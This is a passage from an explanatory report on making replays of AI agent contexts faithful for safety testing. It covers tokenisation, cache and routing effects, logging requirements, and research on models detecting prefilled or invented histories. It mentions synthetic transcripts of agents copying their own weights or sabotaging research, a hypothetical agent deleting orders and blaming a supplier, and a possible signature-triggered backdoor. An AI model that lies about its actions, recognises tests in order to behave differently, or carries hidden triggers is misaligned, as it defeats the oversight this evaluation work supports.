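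In their main experiment, Dong and Qin computed how a model's weights would change after one round of learning from a batch of its own replies, then repeated the calculation with the same replies split into tokens differently. Splitting about one token in 25 moved the update 0.556 times as far as swapping in a different batch of replies did. These shifts partly agreed in direction from batch to batch, so they wouldn't fully cancel out over many batches. The result has little bearing on a frozen model's next reply and matters more for systems that learn from their own logs. The split rate was also far above any they found in practice.

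Re-encoding technically introduces a systematic shift, because the tokeniser makes the same 24 changes in each of a thousand replays. The shift is probably tiny in most contexts.

The Agent Lightning team also lists two causes that are more serious because they change the text as well as the tokens. One is the chat template, which can differ between programs that run the same model. The other is the way tool calls are processed. The model writes a tool call as text, a parser turns it into a structured object, and the software later turns that object back into text for the next context. Spacing and formatting can change on the way, and some parsers silently correct errors. In the cases Dong and Qin constructed, reapplying the chat template left the text unchanged in 2 of 6, and converting a tool call back into text left it unchanged in 0 of 9. The shop agent has made nearly 300 tool calls,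 so its rebuilt history could differ from the tokens it wrote at almost every step. If the agent wrote a malformed command on day 9, the rebuilt history may show a correct one.

The tester needs the prompt exactly as the model received it at step 300, with its mistakes and corrections. The tokens the model originally wrote won't match it, because the harness was also rebuilding the history in deployment, and by step 300 the context contained the corrected command.

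Engineers who train agents ran into this problem first, because they need to score the same tokens that the model sampled. LMSYS (2026), the group behind the serving program SGLang, calls the solution "token-in, token-out", meaning that the trainer uses the exact tokens the serving program read and wrote. *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes a training system that stores the prompt and reply token IDs with each message and never converts them back to text. vLLM has returned both sets of IDs on request since version 0.10.2, but customers of closed models can't always get them. Microsoft notes in its Agent Lightning documentation that OpenAI's public API returns token probabilities but not token IDs, and warns that identical requests can become substantially different tokens under different serving programs.

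### Activations and the cache

As a model reads its context, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. The key/value cache stores some of them. Ronacher argues that resending the tokens restores the text but not the exact working state the model had built. If that were true in any important sense, the context would not be the model's whole state, and resending the tokens could not reproduce that state.

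The structure of the network mostly rules it out. Write $h_i^{(\ell)}$ for the activations of token $i$ at layer $\ell$. In a standard language model each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so

$$h_i^{(0)} = E_\theta(x_i, i), \qquad h_i^{(\ell)} = F_\theta^{(\ell)}\big(h_1^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, h_i^{(\ell-1)}\big).$$

The first layer's input depends on the tokens and their positions, and each later layer depends on the one below it. So every activation, and every cache entry computed from one, is a function of the weights and the tokens up to that point. This is why recomputing the cache gives the same numbers. When Anthropic's reasoning bug dropped old reasoning, the tokens changed, so the server could no longer use its cache and had to process the text again. Anthropic believes this is why some users hit their usage limits so fast.

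Ronacher is right about the last few digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. Suppose a server adds up numbers in blocks of 32, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. It needs five blocks if it handles the cached and new tokens separately (three and two), but four if it processes all 128 together. Computers round after each addition, so the two totals can differ slightly. This is ordinary rounding error, with the same effects as the rounding described below.

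The argument fails if somebody changes the cache. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B a prompt describing a terse emergency nurse. At each step they overwrote its cache with that of a separate run, whose prompt described an anxious coding student. Asked about a dead sourdough starter, the model apologised and said "um" like the student. It used about 25 of the student's typical phrases per 100 words, though the text also became repetitive.

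The imported cache contained the student's earlier words as well as the student's prompt, which could explain the effect. So the researchers also ran the two prompts side by side over an identical sequence of generated tokens and swapped only the cache. The model's internal state, measured in a late layer, still moved towards the student. The test used one pair of characters and ten short samples per condition, too few to estimate the effect in general, but it shows that with an edited cache the visible tokens no longer determine what the model computes. A provider that compresses its cache to save memory in effect edits it, and a replay without the same compression would start from a different state.

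In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, changed Claude models' activations directly and tested whether a model accepts the words in its own turn as its own. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and prefilled the answer with a random word such as "bread". When asked on the next turn whether it had meant to say that, the model typically replied that the word was an accident.

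Lindsey then extracted the activation pattern for "bread" and added it to the model's activations on the original sentence, before the prefilled word. Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often, and in some replies it claimed to have meant the word and made up a reason. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the effect appeared only with injection in layers a little past the middle of the network. Injecting the same pattern after the prefilled word, on the tokens of the follow-up question, had no similar effect. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

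A written history can supply whatever memory of intention this result shows, because without an injection, the activations on the sentence follow from the sentence. The model did seem to refer back to what it had been about to say. The tokens alone did not determine its answer, because Lindsey's injection changed the activations and left the tokens unchanged. But if a model answered "bread" by itself through a very unlikely draw, its earlier activations would be exactly the same as in the test where Lindsey typed the word. It would disown its own word just as often, because it has evidence about whether a word was likely but none about who wrote it.

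Similarly, if deleting the orders was out of character for the agent, its earlier activations don't point towards the deletion, whether the agent or the tester wrote that step.

For an ordinary model that nobody interferes with, this gap adds only rounding noise. It becomes a systematic shift if the operator compresses the cache, edits it, or steers the model by adding patterns to its activations, and the test doesn't include the same change. The operator usually knows about such changes, but a customer may not.

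### Rounding and batch size

Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. In an example from Thinking Machines, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines argues that a language model's ordinary calculations still give identical results every time if the whole batch of work is the same. It therefore rejects, for language models, the popular explanation that replies vary because a graphics chip runs thousands of calculations in parallel and adds up the results in whatever order they finish.

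A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the server divides up the additions. Each user's result therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is, which the user can't see or control.

Thinking Machines sent Qwen3-235B the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. There were 80 different replies, and the most common occurred 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 replies were the same.

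A temperature of zero makes the effect of rounding differences look larger than it is. Suppose two candidate tokens have scores of 10.000 and 9.999, and rounding swaps them. At a temperature of 1, the probability of the first token falls from 50.025% to 49.975%, a change too small to notice. At zero, the model chooses the second token instead of the first, and the rest of the reply may differ as well. Testers sometimes set the temperature to zero to make results stable, but this makes near-ties less stable.

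*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, reports larger effects on reasoning models, where a small difference early in a long chain of reasoning can grow. For one 7-billion-weight reasoning model, again at a temperature of zero, accuracy varied by up to 9% and reply length by up to 9,000 tokens, depending on the type and number of chips and the batch size. It's not clear that the model was really worse on some of the machines, because each configuration gives only one answer per question at that setting, and some of the 9% may be the kind of chance variation found between two sets of random draws. Either way, a single benchmark run on a single machine is an unreliable measurement.

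Changing the serving software can cause bigger errors. Yao, Liu and colleagues ran the same weights in a training program and in vLLM, and for some tokens one program gave a probability of 1 and the other gave 0. Dong and Qin attribute mismatches of this kind to differences in the programs' calculations and numerical precision. If a model is tested in one program and deployed in another, the difference is present in every call and is a systematic shift, even though each part of it is a rounding decision.

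Replays limit the effect of ordinary rounding. In a live 300-step run, a token flipped by rounding at step 5 can change every later context. In a replay of step 300, the first 299 steps are fixed, so rounding can affect only the reply. With the same software and similar hardware, batch-size effects are close to pure noise and usually much smaller than the sampling error in a thousand replays.

Deterministic serving is possible but slower. In Thinking Machines' test, an 8-billion-weight model took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short replies on standard vLLM and 55 seconds on the deterministic version, or 42 after some improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34%, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines' improved version. In one of its tests, 50 samples with varying batches produced up to 18 different outputs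 on standard SGLang and only one on the deterministic version. SGLang can also draw its random numbers from a seed supplied with the request, so the same input and seed give the same reply at any temperature. At the time of the post, the deterministic version did not support mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token, and setups that split a model across more than two chips needed further changes.

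A tester estimating how often the agent lies doesn't need determinism, because the estimate requires many different draws. Determinism is useful for checking the replay itself. If the server is deterministic and the log holds the seed, the replay must return the original reply token for token, and any difference means that something in the context or the setup has changed. Without determinism, a different reply could just be a different draw.

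### Faulty servers and routers

Provider faults can also change a model's output, and they are systematic for the requests they touch. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of hardware: Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics chips and Google's TPUs. In August and early September 2025, three separate faults overlapped:

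- Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for very long contexts.
- A misconfiguration of the TPU servers caused errors in token generation for Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.
- A compiler bug affected the step that selects the most probable tokens, and Claude Haiku 3.5 suffered from it for almost two weeks.

The second fault sometimes gave high probability to the wrong tokens, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English replies, according to snowan's summary of Anthropic's report, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*. The misrouted requests were harder for a tester to notice than a stray Thai character. Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the misrouting from 5 August to 4 September. According to snowan, it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

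Kellogg (2025) notes in *Anthropic full postmortem* that the routing was also "sticky", meaning that a session that had gone to the wrong servers kept going there. This undermines the usual statistics, which assume independent samples. Suppose that 16% of sessions are affected and a tester sends 1,000 replays. If the service routes each replay independently, about 160 go to the wrong servers and the tester can estimate the mixture well. If all the replays belong to one session, there is an 84% chance that none are affected and a 16% chance that all are, so the tester has only one draw from the distribution of servers. Spreading the replays over many sessions, accounts and hours would help.

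Kellogg guessed that the long-context servers ran a differently trained version of the model. If so, those users were getting different weights under the same name, which violated the first premise of the replay claim as well as the rule about arithmetic. A later section covers the same problem for ordinary updates.

Some services do this by design. A router is a program that receives a request and chooses which of several models answers it, usually to send easy questions to a cheaper one. The behaviour distribution of the service is then a mixture,

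$$P(y \mid c, u) = \sum_m \rho(m \mid c, u)\, P_{\theta_m}(y \mid c),$$

where $\rho$ is the probability that the router picks model $m$, and $u$ is anything it considers besides the context, such as the current load or the customer's subscription. If the router looks only at the context, the service still satisfies the replay claim as a whole, provided that the tester's requests pass through the same router. If it also looks at $u$, two identical contexts can have different behaviour distributions.

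Suppose the shop's service uses a large model that admits to the deleted orders 90% of the time and a small one that does so 60% of the time. At quiet times the router sends 70% of such requests to the large model, so the owner gets an honest answer 81% of the time. At busy times it sends only 20% to the large model, and the rate falls to 66%. A tester who works at night, when the service is quiet, would measure 81% and have no reason to doubt it, while one who calls the large model directly would measure 90%.

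A change of settings has much the same effect, even when the model stays the same. Anthropic's 2026 report gives an example as its third cause. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to stop long waits. Users found it less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. A developer who saved every word of a session run at the medium default, then replayed it in May at the restored high default, would have reproduced the text but not the reasoning effort. The OpenAI forecasting errors described in the previous section are probably another example, since OpenAI's researchers suspect they came mainly from a sampling pipeline that differed from production.

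### What a log has to keep

*Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) shows how even careful researchers can fail to reproduce a context exactly. They studied whether language models return to the right answer after giving in to a false correction. They asked small models factual questions, pressed them with a false answer until they adopted it, and saved the conversation at that point. They then ran independent continuations from the saved history.

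In the original study, Llama 3.2 3B recovered in 7 of 46 saved conversations. When the researchers later reran the same 46 on a new setup, it recovered in 16. Randomness was an unlikely explanation, because they used a temperature of zero, and when they sent each of 276 requests three times during the rerun, the three replies to each request were identical.

The researchers had kept the saved histories, fingerprints of the model files, and hashes (short checksums) of the responses, but not the raw bytes of the original requests. They acknowledge that they therefore could not establish that the old and new requests were equivalent. Their first attempt at the rerun had silently changed the request by putting the fields of the output schema, which describes the required answer format, into alphabetical order. They treated that run as a separate condition, restored the original order, and began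 storing a hash of each request body.

The models were small and compressed, and larger ones might be less sensitive to such details. Still, 7 versus 16 out of 46 is the difference between 15% and 35%, and a safety tester would draw quite different conclusions from those two numbers. To replay a call and know that the replay is faithful, a log should hold:

- The raw request, byte for byte, as the harness sent it at that step. This includes the order of fields, the tool definitions and the output schema. A list of messages that software can turn back into a request is not enough.
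- The numbers of all the prompt tokens after the provider has applied its template, and of all the reply tokens. Where the provider doesn't return them, the log should keep any encrypted reasoning blocks unchanged.
- The probability of each reply token. A tester who feeds the saved reply back through the replayed context should get nearly the same probabilities. A large mismatch reveals that something differs, though not what.
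- The sampling settings: temperature, any truncation, the length limit, the seed and the reasoning effort, written out even where the developer relied on the default.
- The identity of the model that answered. For an open model this is a fingerprint of the weights file, including any compression. For a commercial one it is the most specific version name available and, if there is a router, the model it chose.
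- The serving program and its version, the type and number of chips, the numerical precision, and any changes to the cache or activations. A customer of a commercial service can't see most of this and should at least keep the exact time and the session, to compare with the provider's incident reports.
- The version of the harness, and each tool result both in full and as the model received it after clipping.

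## Written histories and how models recognise them

A log with all of these items can exist only for a history that happened. The shop history in which the agent deletes a week of orders on day 12 and blames the supplier's system can't have one, because the tester invented the history.

A recorded history consists of tokens saved unchanged from real calls and real tools. In an invented history, someone other than the tested model wrote at least some of the turns attributed to it. Plenty of test material falls between the two. OpenAI's forecasting study replayed real conversations, but an older model had written the earlier replies in them. A tester can also run the model in a simulated shop, where it writes its own replies to made-up customers, or change one email in a real log.

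The replay claim applies to all of these, provided the tokens match a deployment context. Invented histories almost never match one, and the mismatch is sometimes large enough for the model to detect.

### Why invented turns show

A model has two kinds of evidence about who wrote a passage: the wording and the role label (the control tokens that mark a turn as the assistant's). In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the label separately from the wording by placing the same 150 texts in an assistant, a user and a system message and reading the internal representations of 25 open-weight models. In 13 of them, the representations of the text under the assistant label differed from those of the same text under the other two. Seven of the 13 also generated answers attributing that text to themselves. Qwen3.8-27B gave the answer "you" a probability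 of 0.77 when the text was in its own turn and at most 0.07 when it wasn't. Overwriting a small part of the activations could make a model's answers deny authorship of its own turn or claim authorship of a user's.

The model doesn't need to have written any of the texts. These models track the label, which the chat template adds to invented turns as well as real ones, so a tester gets it without extra work.

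The wording is harder to get right. A model that reads a text can, in principle, compare how likely it was to write each token with how likely somebody else was. Let $p$ be the model's probabilities and $q$ the other author's. The evidence that the other author wrote the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is the likelihood ratio

$$\Lambda = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{q(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})}{p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})}.$$

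Suppose the tester writes a 200-token message for the agent's turn on day 12, and the model is 5% less likely than the tester to write each token. No single token looks odd, but $0.95^{200}$ is about 0.000035, so the tester is about 28,500 times more likely than the model to write the whole message. Even if only one history in a thousand is invented, a reader who did this calculation would be 97% sure that this one was. With a gap of 1% per token, the ratio is only about 7, which is weak evidence. But the shop agent wrote perhaps 30,000 of its 150,000 tokens, and over that length, even a gap of 0.1% per token gives a ratio of about ten trillion.

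The message's low probability is evidence only when compared with its probability under another author. If the model's own text has an average surprise of 0.5 per token (the negative natural logarithm of the token's probability), any 200-token message it writes has a probability of about $e^{-100}$. The calculation also assumes that the reader knows $q$. A model usually doesn't, so the numbers measure the evidence in the text, and real models recover only part of it.

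Some results suggest that models do something like this comparison. Lindsey argues that a model that tells its own words from inserted ones must be estimating how likely it was to produce them. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether it had written certain one-sentence news summaries. The probability that it claimed authorship was 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and near zero for human-written ones. It also denied writing famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence, which it has memorised and can easily predict, so predictability alone can't explain its claims of authorship. G. proposes that the model compares two possible authors, as in the ratio above. The evidence for this is correlational, and G. did not find the part of the network that would make the comparison.

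G. also had the same model write the summaries in character. In its ordinary voice, it claimed the librarian's summaries as its own with probability 0.89 and the pirate's with probability 0.05, although the same weights had produced both.

Invented text can also change behaviour when nobody asks about authorship. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured entropy, the average surprise over a model's possible next tokens, which is near zero when one token is almost certain. They gave each of five chat models the answers that all five had written to the same 20 prompts, and each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The gap between a model's own answers and the others' was missing in models with about 2 billion weights and reached 0.1 to 0.4 at about 70 billion.

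In another of their tests, a user asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and the researchers prefilled its reply with "Haggis is". The rest of the reply had higher entropy than when the user had asked for haggis. Part of the cause seems to be an internal signal for how surprising the latest token was, since increasing that signal raised the entropy. G. and Lindsey conclude that a model's behaviour after a prefill is not natural. However, they used simple prompts and somewhat old models, and don't know how the effect applies to agents, whose contexts mix the model's own text with a lot of tool output.

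### Detection and resistance

The most thorough study of whether models notice written histories is the prefill-awareness paper by Wang and colleagues. A model that objects to a harmful insertion may be objecting only to the harm, so they looked for questions with almost nothing at stake. They had GPT-5 write binary preference questions, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games, and kept 1,527 after removing duplicates, each in seven phrasings. For each model they used only the questions it answered the same way all seven times, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. Eight models had enough stable preferences for the test.

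They then inserted text arguing for the option that the model did not prefer. The text was either half-finished reasoning, the opening of an answer, or a complete earlier turn followed by the user asking for a final choice. The model itself had written the text when instructed to argue for a given side.

The researchers scored two outcomes. Detection means that the model, when asked afterwards whether any of its text had been inserted, answers "not me". It has to answer at once, without reasoning. Resistance means that its final choice departs from the inserted one, whether or not it notices anything. For Claude Opus 4.5:

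| What the researchers inserted | Detected | Resisted without detecting | Detected but went along |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-finished reasoning | 34% | 25% | 11% |
| Opening of the answer | 35% | 12% | 28% |
| A complete earlier turn | 9% | 28% | 4% |

Opus 4.5 never said "not me" about text that nobody had tampered with. The detection rates are low estimates because the question was deliberately terse. Under the strongest prompting Wang and colleagues tried, Opus 4.5 caught 95% of the inserted reasoning. Rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the three open-weight models were close to zero.

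The bottom row matters most for a tester who writes long histories, because those histories consist of invented earlier turns. Opus 4.5 seldom identified such turns, but it often went back to its own preference anyway. In about half of the cases where it resisted an invented turn, it gave its natural answer without mentioning that turn. A tester who searched these replies for suspicious remarks would find none, even though the invented turn had failed to commit the model to the intended position.

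Detection and resistance depend on different features of an insertion. When another model reworded an insertion but kept its argument, the odds of detection rose by a factor of 4.7 for Opus 4.5 and 22.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but not for Gemini 3 Flash. Rewording had little effect on resistance in any model. When the insertion argued against Opus 4.5's preference instead of for it, the odds of resistance rose by a factor of 32, while the odds of detection rose by a factor of less than two.

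One of the headline rates is partly an artefact. Anthropic doesn't let outsiders prefill Claude's real reasoning, so the researchers typed it into the visible reply between thinking tags. When Opus 4.5 explained why it had flagged inserted reasoning, it pointed to the structure of the reply in 97% of cases, mostly to those tags, which it rarely writes in answer to a casual question. Its explanations for the other two forms mostly cited a voice that didn't sound like its own. (A model's explanation isn't always the real cause of its answer.)

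Low detection rates can also mean that the insertion was too subtle for the model. Gemma 3 27B flagged 1% of insertions rewritten in capital letters with exclamation marks and 96% of those rewritten in cutesy internet baby talk.

The researchers repeated the test with 331 higher-stakes questions about ethics and things like seeking power. With inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5's resistance rose from 49% to 87%, while its detection fell to roughly chance. When it objected, it blamed the question or called the earlier text its own mistake, and almost never said somebody else had written it.

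Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) are more pessimistic about recognition in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* They started replies to harmful requests with compliant openings, let ten open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion weights finish them, and asked each model whether it had meant to say that. No model was reliable. Among requests where the opening had changed whether the model refused, the models said they had intended 25.3% of the replies. The figure was 12.7% for Qwen3-14B, which was best at telling intended replies from unintended ones.

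The wording of the question strongly affected the answers. When asked whether anyone had tampered with the reply, three of the Qwen models answered no nearly every time, whether or not the reply had been prefilled. So a model that calls its reply an accident may not have detected that someone else wrote the opening.

The two papers mostly agree where they overlap, since Wang and colleagues also found almost no detection in open-weight models. The strong results come from Claude models. The newest Claude model in the study is Opus 4.6, which is well behind Claude Fable 5.2. G. and Lindsey found that the effect grows with size, which suggests that current models are probably better at detection.

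### Longer transcripts, success and hidden tags

Preference questions are very different from a 30-day agent run. Wang and colleagues also used 500 synthetic transcripts in which an agent does something egregious, such as copying out its own weights or sabotaging research. They cut each transcript off near the end and had the tested model continue it. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 said "not me" for 88% of the transcripts.

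This is the figure that should worry safety testers most, but it has no control. There are no genuine transcripts of Opus 4.5 doing such things, so nobody can measure how often it would deny that they were its own. A model that disowned every disgraceful transcript would score just as well.

Recent models stop the misconduct more often than older ones. GPT-5.2 declined to continue it in about 94% of cases, compared with about 58% for Claude 3 Haiku. The researchers point out that this could come from better alignment or from a better understanding that the earlier actions were wrong. It could also come from recognising the prefill or the test, in which case the improvement is weak evidence of how the models behave in deployment.

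Harmless transcripts provide the missing control. The researchers took runs by six models on software tasks and in simulated conversations, then asked each model which runs were its own. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of its own runs that a model claims and the share of other models' runs that it rejects, so guessing scores 50%. With the basic question, Opus 4.5 scored 80% on software runs and 52% on chats, while GPT-5.2 scored 41% and 74%. Asking Opus 4.5 to reason first lowered its score on software runs to 52%. If the models could recognise their own work, their scores should vary less with the task and the prompt.

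Some of the cues had nothing to do with authorship. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a software run as their own if it had succeeded. When shown a successful run by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed it and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly every software run, including most of its own successful ones. A model can therefore disown a history it really produced, so a denial doesn't show that the history looks fake.

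Another cue came from the test software. When Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, reloaded saved messages from GPT-5.2, it added a hidden tag containing a string of encoded data to the end of each. The tags were visible only in the raw requests, not in the transcript viewer, but they were in Opus 4.5's input, and it sometimes cited them as evidence. On chat logs it answered "not me" 34% of the time with the tags and 10% without. On software runs the rate was lower with the tags, 43% against 51% without, but with only 47 runs in each group that difference could easily be chance.

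To compare models on equal terms, the researchers also gave 14 of them the same 198 conversations, either untouched or with one assistant turn replaced by text from a different source, usually one of six other chat models or an older model from the same family. Each model rated how likely a given turn was to be a replacement. The score is the chance that a replaced turn gets a higher rating than an untouched one, so guessing scores 0.5. Opus 4.6 scored 0.80 and GPT-4o scored 0.43. A score below 0.5 means that GPT-4o tended to rate untouched turns slightly higher than replaced ones.

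This test measures whether a model notices a turn that doesn't fit its neighbours, such as a formal list of resources in the middle of a casual chat. That is narrower than self-recognition, because the conversations came from public datasets. The tested models had not written the original turns, and only six of the 14 had written any of the replacements.

When the researchers asked the models to continue these conversations, fewer than 1% of each model's replies mentioned tampering. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned it unprompted. In *Prefill awareness*, an earlier forum post on the same work, Africa, Souly and colleagues also called the ability inconsistent and shallow and said that it rarely surfaces spontaneously. This is somewhat reassuring for testers, but the silent return to a preferred answer in the smaller test shows that there can be an effect even when a model doesn't remark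 on the tampering.

### Why the replay claim survives

In these experiments, every cue that lets a model tell its own past from a forgery is in the tokens: the role label, an unusual voice, thinking tags, a block of encoded data, or a choice that the model seldom makes. Success at this therefore doesn't show that the model knows anything beyond its context. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of models' self-awareness, describes recognising one's own text as a judgement based on regularities in the text, not on recall. Gemini's "memory" of another model's run fits this description well.

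G. and Lindsey have more direct evidence. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered a question, such as the one about a food, and then judged whether the start of its answer had been prefilled. After the answer was complete, the researchers overwrote the cached activations of the user's question with those of a question about haggis, which was enough to change the verdict. The model seems to work out who wrote the answer only when asked, by comparing it with the question, and to keep no separate record from the time of writing. As in Lindsey's activation-injection experiment, the researchers had to interfere with the network to get a different verdict from the same tokens.

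If the shop's real agent had by chance written exactly the 200 tokens that the tester typed, it would be just as suspicious of them on day 30 as the tested model is. The replay therefore measures suspicion correctly, but in a context that deployed agents will almost never encounter.

Detection rates even give a rough size for the mismatch. A detector can't do better than the difference between the things it compares. If it flags a share $h$ of invented contexts and a share $f$ of real ones, then

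$$d_{TV}(\text{invented contexts}, \text{real contexts}) \ge h - f.$$

This inequality relies on the replay claim, because it assumes that the model's verdict depends only on the tokens. Opus 4.5 detected 35% of inserted openings and never raised a false alarm, so for those questions the distance was at least about 0.35. The earlier guarantee, that the rate of any behaviour differs by no more than the distance between the contexts, then allows an error of 35 percentage points or more, though the real error could be much smaller. A detection rate of zero doesn't show that the distance is zero, since the model may have missed the difference or may not report it.

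The size of this bias depends on how much the model's behaviour changes when it doesn't treat the earlier turns as its own. For example, the shop agent might confess to the deletion 60% of the time when it treats those turns as its own and 95% of the time when it doesn't, since it is easier to report somebody else's mistake. If it disowns 88% of the invented histories and none of the real ones, a test with invented histories would measure a confession rate of about 91%, when the true rate is 60%. Nobody has measured how often a real model confesses in each case, and the bias could be much smaller. But in most tests of honesty, it would probably make the model look more honest than it is.

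### Repairs

Having the tested model write its own history is the obvious fix, but it works only if the model writes under the same conditions as in deployment. In Wang and colleagues' preference test, the model wrote the insertions under instructions to argue for a given side, and Opus 4.5 still detected up to 35% of them. G.'s pirate is another example of text that is foreign to a model because the same weights produced it under a different prompt.

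A cleaner method is to run the model in a simulated shop with its normal prompt and wait for the deletion. At day 12 the context holds about 60,000 tokens. If the agent deletes the orders once in 10,000 draws at that step, finding one deletion takes about 10,000 calls, which cost $120 for cached input at the Claude Fable 5.2 price given earlier. Finding a behaviour that occurs once in a million draws would cost $12,000, so this method suits behaviour that is only moderately rare.

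Sampling repeatedly from one ordinary history can also produce unrepresentative failures. Suppose that in 1% of shops the owner has written something ambiguous, like "clear out the old orders", and the agent then deletes a week of live orders 5% of the time. In all other shops it does so once in 100,000 times. About 98% of real deletions then follow an ambiguous instruction. A tester who samples from one ordinary history until the agent deletes the orders gets a deletion the model really produced, but in a situation that accounts for only 2% of real cases. An agent that has misread an instruction may well explain itself differently from one that deleted the orders for no visible reason. The remedy is to sample across many varied histories, which takes more work.

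Imitating the model's style is easier. When Wang and colleagues gave the writer of the insertions five examples of the model's natural answers, Opus 4.5's detection rates fell from 34% to 6%, from 35% to 0% and from 9% to 0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's detection rate for inserted reasoning fell from 89% to 4%. This is the paper's most encouraging result for testers, but the texts were short answers to trivial questions, and resistance fell by less than detection did. In the shared conversations, however, some models were slightly more suspicious of text that one model had written in another's style, or had paraphrased, than of plain replacements, so clumsy imitation can itself raise suspicion.

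A tester ought to remove the mismatch in style, because a real history wouldn't contain it. The deletion is out of character for the agent, but it would be just as out of character if the agent had really done it, so any suspicion it causes belongs in the test.

Customers' emails need the same care. In a test of *PersonaForge* (2026), a system that simulates users, people judged whether transcripts came from real users after the researchers had evened out formatting and length. They were right 51.6% of the time, close to chance. That is a good result for the simulator, but the test used only 16 transcripts per condition, and a language model may pick up differences that people miss.

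Matching formats is tedious but takes few resources. The tester has to compare raw requests, because a transcript viewer may not show details such as the hidden tags. The tester should also copy the form of real tool calls and error messages.

The most reliable fix is to start from a recording of a real session. OpenAI has found that models rarely mistake replayed real traffic for a test. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a check for tests that continue a real session. A judge compares the continued session with a real one from a separate set and picks the more realistic. The judge does the same for the original session, and the researchers look at the gap between the two scores. Some real sessions look odd, and this comparison avoids blaming the test for oddness that was already in the original. A third of the sessions in the separate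 set contain misbehaviour, so that misbehaviour alone doesn't reveal a test.

A history recorded from one model is still text that another model didn't write. But if the shop's owner switches to a newer model on day 20, the deployed model also starts with 19 days of another model's turns. The mixed history is accurate for that shop, and rewriting it in the new model's voice would make the test less realistic.

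### What a tester cannot invent

Skill doesn't help with some contents, because the tester would need information that only someone else has, or that nobody has yet.

Digital signatures are the clearest example. The sender computes a signature from a message and a secret key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, but nobody can feasibly produce a valid one without the secret key. Suppose the shop's supplier signs its invoices and the agent checks each one before paying. The tester can write a convincing invoice but can't produce a valid signature for it. A copy of a recorded invoice still passes, because the check uses only the message, the signature and the public key, and copying changes none of them. The same is true of the reasoning blocks that Anthropic requires developers to return unchanged.

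A forged signature won't always reveal to a model that it is being tested. Although the flaw is in the tokens, a model normally can't do the arithmetic to verify a signature while reading, so it needs a tool to detect the forgery. The tester may control that tool and can make it report success. Faking the result won't work if the agent can run its own code and already knows the supplier's public key, for instance from its training data.

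Signatures also matter when a model does not recognise a context as invented. A model could in principle have a hidden tendency to misbehave only when it sees a message with a valid signature from a particular key. Replaying invented contexts would never trigger this behaviour, but replaying a recorded context that contains such a message would.

Records vary in how private they are. A tester can make up a customer, an address and a parcel number, but the carrier's website will have no record of the parcel and the customer's bank will have none of the payment. A real shop's log is consistent because real events produced it, but a tester has to make the invented details agree with one another over 150,000 tokens: order totals with bank deposits, stock levels with sales, and the times of emails with the times of the commands that answered them.

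Using the log means keeping real people's data, so a careful operator will often remove the names first. This changes the tokens, and placeholders where customers' names should be are a sign that the agent isn't doing real work. Replacing each name with a plausible one throughout the log is harder to notice, but it invalidates any signature over the changed text.

A tester working in December 2026 can set the shop's clock to March 2027, but cannot know which suppliers will have gone bankrupt by then, what the new tax rules will require, or how customers will write about a product that doesn't exist yet. A frozen model without web access won't detect the tester's wrong guesses, since its weights contain nothing about March either. But the deployed agent will encounter contexts that weren't in the test, and the test can't show how it behaves in them.

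A recording made in March contains the right events, but by then the model has been in use for three months, so the recording comes too late for the decision to release it. It is still useful for monitoring that model and for testing its successor, although for the successor it is a history that another model wrote.

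## Memory that is retrieved from outside the context

A recording of the shop agent's call on day 30 contains the notes the harness had loaded by then, but not those still in the store. The missing notes don't affect the reply on day 30, but they can affect the next one, because the harness searches the store again and adds what it finds to the next context.

### How a note reaches the model

In some systems, the model writes notes for later retrieval by calling a tool during the conversation. An early example is MemGPT (2023), which treats the context window like a computer's working memory and outside storage like its disk, and lets the model move text between the two. In other systems, a separate model reads the conversations and extracts short statements from them.

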